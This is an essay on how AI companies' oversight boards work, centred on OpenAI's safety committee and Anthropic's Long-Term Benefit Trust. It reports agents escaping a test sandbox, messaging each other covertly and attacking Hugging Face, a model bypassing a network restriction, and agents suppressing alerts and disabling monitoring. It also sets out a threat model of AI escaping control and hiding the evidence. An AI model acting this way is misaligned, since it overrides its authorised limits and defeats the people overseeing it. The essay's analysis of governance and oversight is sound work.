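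OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a more demanding process. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. The first review is an improvement, because decisions about unreleased models were the ones a board was most likely to miss. But the post says that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and overseen by" the committee.

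"May" could mean that minor decisions don't go to the committee, since OpenAI makes too many for four or five part-time directors to examine each one. But then someone in the company chooses which decisions are serious enough for the committee, and that choice could matter more than the committee's vote. "May" is also an odd word for an approval right, because if the contract gives the committee a say over a decision, management should not be free to leave it out. The wording might be loose, and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the contract.

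The committee can't take part in decisions that must be made too quickly for it to meet, but it can insist on rules for them and check whether staff followed those rules. Since the summer, OpenAI has aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring picks up worrying behaviour by a model. If the alert suggests a serious security breach and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A newer system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

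### The dispute over the preparedness team

The committee's view of catastrophic risk also depends on who tests the models. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*), but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

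OpenAI and Constantin disagree less than it seems, since both accept that senior people in existing teams now handle separate subjects, such as biology and cyber operations. OpenAI says that they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, while Constantin complains that no single team has an overall view of the risks any more. Jain might have that view. But if a model were moderately dangerous in several ways at once, each team could report a tolerable risk, and the committee would have to notice the combination itself.

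### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee affects decisions is Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial in May 2026. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said that on many other occasions, the committee's requests for information before a final review had delayed a model, and that nobody had pushed back.

OpenAI had a reason to want such testimony, because an active committee was a good answer to Musk's claim that the for-profit business had overshadowed the nonprofit's mission. But Kolter was under oath, and he gave a specific number of formal requests that could be checked against OpenAI's records, so dismissing his account as ethics washing would be unreasonable.

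We don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. It might have been worried about biological weapons or about how a chatbot talks to teenagers, since its mandate covers both. A three-day delay to read a report is also very different from a three-month delay to build a safeguard. The testimony is therefore good evidence that such a committee can slow a release, but it doesn't show that this one has done so over a long-term safety issue.

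The committee could have ordered a delay rather than "requested" one. It may never need to give an order, because managers know that it can and find it hard to refuse a request from someone with a veto. Or it may have asked only for things that management was willing to give. The lack of pushback fits either explanation. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission, which was due about a year after the restructuring, to say when and how the committee has used its authority.

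### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot".

Not For Private Gain's account of the preceding weeks shows that many decisions did not involve a release. In May, staff noticed agents exchanging messages but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, people investigating suspicious activity traced it to an evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The monitors that read a model's chain of thought were not running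 on these tests. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped here. The committee could have helped only through its oversight of development, for instance by requiring monitors on every risky test or by insisting that staff report any escape to it. We don't know whether it did either, or whether anyone told it about the earlier failures.

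OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. This is the only major safety event of 2026 in which the company publicly gave the committee a role, and it is clearly a long-term safety issue. OpenAI published a technical report in late August, and METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risk, published their own investigation the same day. But it is unclear what the committee asked for or changed. The committee was also awkwardly placed to oversee the investigation, because a thorough one would cover whether the committee itself should have known more.

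On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office had negotiated the 2025 agreement, sued OpenAI and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation over the incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight" and broke its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

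No court has tested these allegations yet. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta brought the case under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, not as a dispute over the 2025 agreement, so a judge may never rule on the committee's powers. The case could still force OpenAI to disclose what the Foundation's directors knew.

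### Who stopped the training?

OpenAI paused its own work several times after the incident. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "critical" level in cyber operations. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can break into many well-defended systems without human help (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*). OpenAI halted any work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. By 18 August it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

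Another model in training bypassed a network restriction on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome.

Help Net Security reports that these pauses caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The pauses show that an AI company can accept more than small corrections, and can stop work over a danger that has not yet reached its customers. But OpenAI presented the pauses as its own decisions, and no public account credits the committee with them.

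The same is true of OpenAI's decision in September to classify GPT-6 Astra as critical for cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group was responsible for that judgement, but the committee oversees the process. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached the critical level, because the existing text did not specify the safeguards such a model would need. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not done so by the time Astra reached that level, and argues that the company was improvising. A committee with a mandate for long-term safety could have demanded those safeguards a year earlier, when there was no rush. OpenAI's committee may have tried, but the company has not said so.

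OpenAI then decided not to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain explained that it was less likely to give up on a difficult task, but that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Because such behaviour is linked to loss of control, supporters of a long-term mandate would want a board to stop this kind of release.

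But the explanation came from the head of safety systems. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers, and neither article mentions the committee. In its November post, OpenAI describes the committee's oversight in general but says only that "we" are holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

Management may have acted alone, or the committee may have asked for the delay in private. Executives may also have delayed the release because they expected the committee to block it, in which case the committee's power had an effect without being used. These explanations have very different implications for the value of ethics boards, and the public evidence doesn't favour any of them. The case does show that a strong internal safety team can sometimes be enough to delay a release, at least while the chief executive agrees with it.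 In September Altman was calling for the industry to slow down.

### Why Christiano joined

Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee on 9 September 2026, between the August pauses and the September one. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed that "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk", and he hoped to offer the committee expertise and help. He was encouraged that its other members took the issue seriously.

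Christiano fears what could happen once AI systems can do all of a laboratory's AI research. Each improvement would make the automated researchers better or more numerous, which would speed up the next improvement. He thinks that within six months this could produce more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade, and he expects the resulting systems to be superintelligent. Developers train their agents to maximize reward, which may give an agent a motive to escape human control and hide the evidence. If people build superintelligence without better ways to align it, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and says that most people could then die.

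In a footnote, he estimated the risk that a rapid acceleration in AI will lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. These are his personal estimates, and he says they aren't based on a precise model. They don't measure the chance of human extinction or the risk from OpenAI alone. A steady risk of 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so his figures imply that the risk rises to roughly 6% a year after the first year.

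Christiano's appointment gives the safety committee a second member who can question OpenAI's researchers on technical details. It may also give the nonprofit the second independent director that the attorneys general required, if he stays off the company's board.

The committee's clearest power is over releases, but the danger Christiano describes arises mainly from how OpenAI trains its models and uses them in its own research. If OpenAI's managers wanted to let a new model run most of the company's research, Christiano would have to rely on the unpublished approval right to stop them. He says AI developers can slow development "as necessary", but he doesn't say whether the committee could order OpenAI to do so.

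### Since October

In October, OpenAI dismissed the three safety employees who wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders in ways their jobs did not allow. One of them had been working on an agreement between companies to keep advanced models easy to monitor, and discussing it with board members and executives. They sent their letter to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because these groups oversee safety at OpenAI.

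Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, to avoid designs that make its models harder to monitor, and to tell staff clearly how they may work with outside experts. Their letter gives only one side of an employment dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't discuss. But the committee can act on the requests without deciding who was right. Whether to build a model that people can't monitor is about as clear a long-term safety question as a board could face, and it comes up during development.

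Early that month, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI had reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so the need for an answer was already clear.

In mid-November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine its models and safeguards from within. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the plan to its commitments under a White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the access fell short of what Altman had pledged in September. The agreements partly meet the first of the three requests, though it is unclear whether the committee was involved. As far as is publicly known, the committee has not answered the letter, and OpenAI has not credited the committee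 with any decision made since October.

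## Oversight that a company cannot easily withdraw

OpenAI cannot abolish its safety committee without breaking commitments it made to two attorneys general. Most companies have made no such commitments about their ethics boards. Google cancelled its external council nine days after announcing it, and a reorganisation ended DeepMind's health panel. Neither body had much *entrenchment*, meaning how hard it is for a company to dissolve a board, replace its members or narrow its mandate.

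How hard it is for a company to remove an oversight board depends mainly on whose consent the company needs. A committee of directors lasts only as long as the directors want it. If a board's rights are in the company's charter, shareholders have to vote to remove them, often by a supermajority (well over half of the votes). If the rights are in a law, legislators have to change it. These protections preserve a board's existence better than its influence, because the company can still weaken the board without changing any rules, by giving it no staff or telling it about plans too late.

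### Why long-term safety needs a board that lasts

A board that works on product issues can do useful work quickly. Suppose a company brings its board one product a month and has a 20% chance of abolishing the board at the end of each year. On average, the board will last five years and review sixty products. Abolishing it would be a loss, but the products it had already improved would stay improved.

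A board meant to stop one extremely dangerous project might wait years for that project to arrive, so it gains a lot from being hard to remove. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the project comes up and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance that the company abolishes the board that year. The chance that the board still exists when the project arrives is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 36%. If stronger protections cut the yearly chance of abolition to 5%, the figure would be about 69%.

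The calculation is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the company is equally likely to abolish the board every year. A company has the most reason to abolish a board when the board is about to cost it a lot of money. Toner and McCauley left OpenAI's board after its attempt to dismiss Altman failed, even though the directors had the legal right to dismiss him.

Entrenchment protects bad boards as well as good ones. If the members are incompetent, or their rules no longer fit the technology, they could obstruct useful work for years. Designers therefore usually leave some way to change or end a board, and the board's independence depends a great deal on who can do so.

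### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the best-known attempt to make oversight inside an AI company hard to withdraw. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who advised the company, describes the trust as Anthropic's main addition to this legal form.

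In 2023 Anthropic created a class of stock, Class T, and gave all of it to the trust. The stock pays no dividends and generally carries no vote on ordinary shareholder business, but it lets the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of directors they could elect rose in stages as time passed and Anthropic raised money, and Anthropic said the trust would choose a majority of the board within four years. The trust can now elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

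The trustees cannot give management orders. They have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, and no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). If they thought a model was too dangerous, they could advise the directors and executives to stop it. If that failed, they could replace the directors they chose with people who would stop it, but that takes time, and the company might finish training the model first.

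The trust's four directors are a majority of the seven on the board, whereas the failed plan for DeepMind would have given independents only three of nine seats. But if the other three directors oppose them, a single defection is enough to defeat them. thezvi calls one of the four seats "trickier" than the rest in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Once elected, the directors also owe their duties to the company, not the trust, and can disagree with the trustees, who can only persuade or remove them.

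### Who could overrule the trust

Anthropic's shareholders originally had the power to change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe for an experimental structure, and planned to raise the required supermajority as the trust gained power. A LessWrong post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that the override might make the trust's power over directors meaningless, since investors could remove that power as soon as the trustees used it against them.

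Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, answered part of this criticism. He said that Amazon and Google, which had invested billions of dollars, owned no voting shares and so would not count towards any supermajority. This reply mattered because critics worried most about those two investors. But other investors could still vote, and outsiders could not easily work out how many of them would have to agree.

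Israel was speaking some months after OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, investors and clients had asked him whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. One difference is that Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public's, whereas OpenAI's had no duty to increase profits. This probably makes a sudden clash with investors less likely, but it also gives an Anthropic director who doesn't want to halt a profitable model a respectable legal reason not to.

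In a Harvard Law School paper that Fortune (2026) discussed in June, Fried and Reiter also focused on the override. They considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but did not think Anthropic had resolved the tension between its mission and its investors. They noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Having an agreed way to end the trust may have prevented a chaotic fight like the one at OpenAI, but it also meant that the trust was not well protected from investors.

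### What the share offering changed

Anthropic has since changed who holds power over it. In September 2026 it asked shareholders to approve a new class of stock that would give its seven co-founders control of most corporate votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. It went public in November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company now has five classes of common stock.

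| Class | Who holds it | What its holders can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A limited set of special matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
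| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors |

Public investors cannot outvote the founders, however many shares they buy, and have no say over the trust's directors. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the rules for amending the trust's stock are separate from those for ordinary votes. thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

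The trust is therefore better protected against Wall Street than it was against its earlier investors. The main threat to it now comes from the people inside the company whose decisions it is supposed to check. In the filing, which Reuters saw in September, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They may be, and they created the trust. But the trust would matter most if the founders were wrong about a model, and they would then have a reason to overrule the trust and much of the power to do so.

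Company leaders who wanted to escape oversight would need their employees' help, which is some protection. Staff at an AI company can be more cautious than its leaders, as the petition at OpenAI suggests. But in November 2023 most of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board, and Anthropic's staff might do the same if the directors appointed by its Long-Term Benefit Trust tried to dismiss its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

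The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each owns more than 240 million ordinary shares, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and these were worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge reduces their personal interest in the share price, but they could still want it to rise so that they have more to give away.

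No founder controls the Class F share alone. A majority of the founders decides how to vote it, and if they can't form a majority, the vote generally follows the split among Class A shareholders. If a hard decision about safety divided the founders evenly, which could happen once one of them had left or abstained, public investors would in effect control the founders' votes on general matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the Class F share goes away once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days. Libnanews adds that a further 450 days must pass first. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors after the share goes away.

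Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone not bound by its mission obtains the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose, according to *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Standard. The trust's power to elect most of the board also has a drawback. Under stock exchange rules, it makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

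Suppliers and lenders can put pressure on a company without holding any votes. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has signed contracts to spend about $895.4 billion, almost entirely on computing power and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within a year, which is slightly more than four times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Before the offering it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could meet a year of these commitments, but not several, even if it delayed a model and lost sales. The share structure protects Anthropic's directors from investors who want more revenue, but the company still needs revenue to meet its commitments.

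Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". A company that gives this warning before selling its shares can more easily defend a costly delay later.

### The trustees and what they have done

Anthropic describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The AI safety expertise was clearest at the beginning, when the five trustees included Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. He left to join the US government's AI Safety Institute, and another trustee, Jason Matheny, left because of a possible conflict of interest. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* called them the trust's two AI safety experts and complained that Anthropic had replaced neither by the end of May 2024. Matheny had left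 months before the writer found out.

Two more of the original trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, finished their terms in January 2026, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined that month but was not among the trustees Lichtenberg listed in October. Those were:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
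- Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined in October

One of the five seats on Anthropic's trust was empty. The other four trustees are distinguished, and at least Stubbs has the scientific training to question a technical argument, but none of them made a career of AI safety research. At least nine people have served on the trust, and only Shah remains from the first group. This turnover matters because a body that has to wait years for a rare decision needs members who remember what the company told them before. It doesn't show that Anthropic forced anyone out, and some trustees had good reasons to leave.

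The trustees choose their successors "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of Cuéllar's appointment. Consultation could be harmless or could amount to a veto. The difference affects how hard the oversight is to withdraw, because a company that influences each appointment can change a board's direction without dismissing anyone.

The trust has acted most clearly in appointing directors. In May 2025 it chose Reed Hastings, the chairman of Netflix. Shah cited Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and "commitment to addressing AI’s societal challenges", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025). In April 2026 it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

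A summary of *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that at least one director chosen by the trust has no visible interest in existential risk, and calls Anthropic's governance weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. thezvi is less hostile but still thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Anthropic's answer is that advanced AI will affect much more than computer science. Shah said the trust needed people who understood how AI was changing economies, security and the balance of power between nations. This is a good argument for having some such people. A drug company's chief executive has also worked in an industry where regulators can keep a product off the market. But directors who can't assess a model's dangers themselves will depend on management's account of them, and the trust was supposed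 to make the board less dependent on people with a stake in the company.

Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, now make up a safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board. This committee could matter more than the trust, since directors can question executives and vote on their proposals. If it cannot stop a model by itself, though, it is closer to an advisory board than an oversight committee.

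The trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions involving AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. No public record shows that its advice has delayed a model or changed a safeguard. Kolter's testimony about OpenAI's committee was vague, but it is better evidence of an effect than anything known about the trust.

### The pledge to pause

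Anthropic's most important policy change in 2026 was a good test of the trust. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed the company to pause development of a model if it could not provide adequate safeguards. In February Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

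Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stopped alone, the less careful ones would set the pace. The same problem arises in the model of two companies racing to build AGI, where a board that cares only about survival may still decide to go ahead. The argument has some force, but a company can nearly always find a competitor close behind it, so a promise to pause only when well ahead may seldom apply.

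Under the policy in place before the change, Anthropic's directors would approve revisions "in consultation with" the trust. The trustees therefore had a right to give their opinion, but not to block a revision. Their advice is not public. They may have supported the change, or opposed it and been overruled.

Later events suggest that the trustees accepted the revision, or at least did not want a conflict over it. If they had considered it a betrayal of Anthropic's mission, they could have removed directors who voted for it, but Hastings was still on the board in October, as its lead independent director. Narasimhan joined about seven weeks after the revision, so in February the trust may not yet have filled all the seats it was entitled to. It also seems to have had only three trustees that month, Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar, and Cuéllar had just arrived.

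Whatever the trustees thought, the case shows that a company can entrench a board and still change the rule the board was meant to uphold. Anthropic was able to change the standard that mattered most for long-term safety without dissolving the trust, replacing its members or touching its stock. To prevent this, Anthropic could have required the trust's consent to any revision that weakened the policy, but that would have given five outsiders a veto over the company's strategy, which Anthropic has always avoided.

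The share offering has not restored the pledge. On thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does. In the filing, Anthropic also presents using AI to speed up AI research as central to its business. A director who wanted to stop such research would now be opposing a plan Anthropic has described to investors.

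### What outside rules require of a board

A company can't change a law through a shareholder vote, so a legal duty may be the hardest for it to withdraw. However, the main rules on frontier AI cover boards less than one might expect.

| Rule | What it requires of a board or committee | Does it cover catastrophic risk? | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The company must make someone responsible for overseeing risk. It can do so by choosing a committee of directors or a suitable independent body | Yes, including loss of control and help with biological weapons | The EU's AI Office | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
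| California's frontier AI law | No committee. Directors must see staff's anonymous safety reports, and the company's responses, at least every three months | Yes: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No committee. The company must describe its internal governance in a published safety framework | Yes, along similar lines to California | An office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
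| White House accord of September 2026 | A board committee, alongside internal controls and an outside auditor | It is about "Super Intelligence" | The outside auditor, and an official whom Trump said he would name | None |

The EU code supports an ethics board most directly, because it accepts "a council or board" as a possible overseer. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act and can try to show its compliance another way. The code also lets a company choose its overseer, so a committee of directors who know little about AI could satisfy it.

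A narrow but useful California rule requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and to pass the reports and the company's responses to directors each quarter. If a report accuses a director or an executive of wrongdoing, the company does not have to send it to that person. The rule helps with one of the hardest problems for any board, learning about an unreleased model from someone other than the managers responsible for it. But quarterly reporting is slow. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so within days, so a report could have reached directors weeks too late.

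California can also penalize a company for breaking the safety framework that the state requires it to publish. But the company may weaken the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that wanted to drop a pledge like Anthropic's would therefore mainly have to explain why.

The penalties vary widely. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day, so a $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would be about $1 billion on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone. Even that might not deter a company that expected a new model to earn $50 billion, especially if it thought the regulator was unlikely to discover the violation.

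Illinois has taken a different approach by passing an audit law. An auditor can tell directors whether staff followed the company's procedures and, unlike an employee, doesn't depend on the managers for a career. But if no committee is responsible for reading the report and demanding changes, a company can pay for an excellent audit and carry on as before.

The White House accord is the only one of these arrangements to call for both a board committee and an outside auditor. Six companies signed it, including Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is voluntary and a court could not enforce it. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, and OpenAI has one with considerably stronger powers, so signing may have required little of either. The accord could matter more at companies that had no such committee. Their directors might also cite it if management later wanted to close the committee, though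 a company could withdraw without penalty.

### Do outside rules replace a company's own board?

None of these rules comes close to letting regulators see every dangerous decision in time and stop it. If regulators could do that, an AI company would have little need for an ethics board on long-term safety. The rules mostly require a company to write down its procedures, follow them and report serious incidents. A developer normally has 15 days to report an incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York. Someone inside the company still has to decide whether to start a training run or let a model work unsupervised overnight.

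Duties imposed from outside a company can strengthen its internal board. The company finds it harder to refuse a committee member a test result that it must also report to a regulator. A director who votes against a profitable release can cite a legal obligation instead of a personal worry. A company is also less likely to close a committee it has named in a document sent to the EU's AI Office.

Listing its shares has given Anthropic another duty of this sort, because investors can sue a company whose prospectus misled them. If Anthropic had overstated its trust's power there, it could have to pay damages. But the duty requires only accuracy. A company can meet it by disclosing that its founders and employees can overrule the trust, without taking that power away from them.

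Outside rules can also do harm if a company treats them as the most it has to do. It might set up the least demanding committee that satisfies the EU code and drop a stronger one that the code doesn't require. Legislators could prevent this by specifying what a committee must be able to do, such as see test results before internal deployment or delay a release. The attorneys general negotiated an agreement that lets OpenAI's committee halt releases, but no rule in the table gives that power to a board at any other company.
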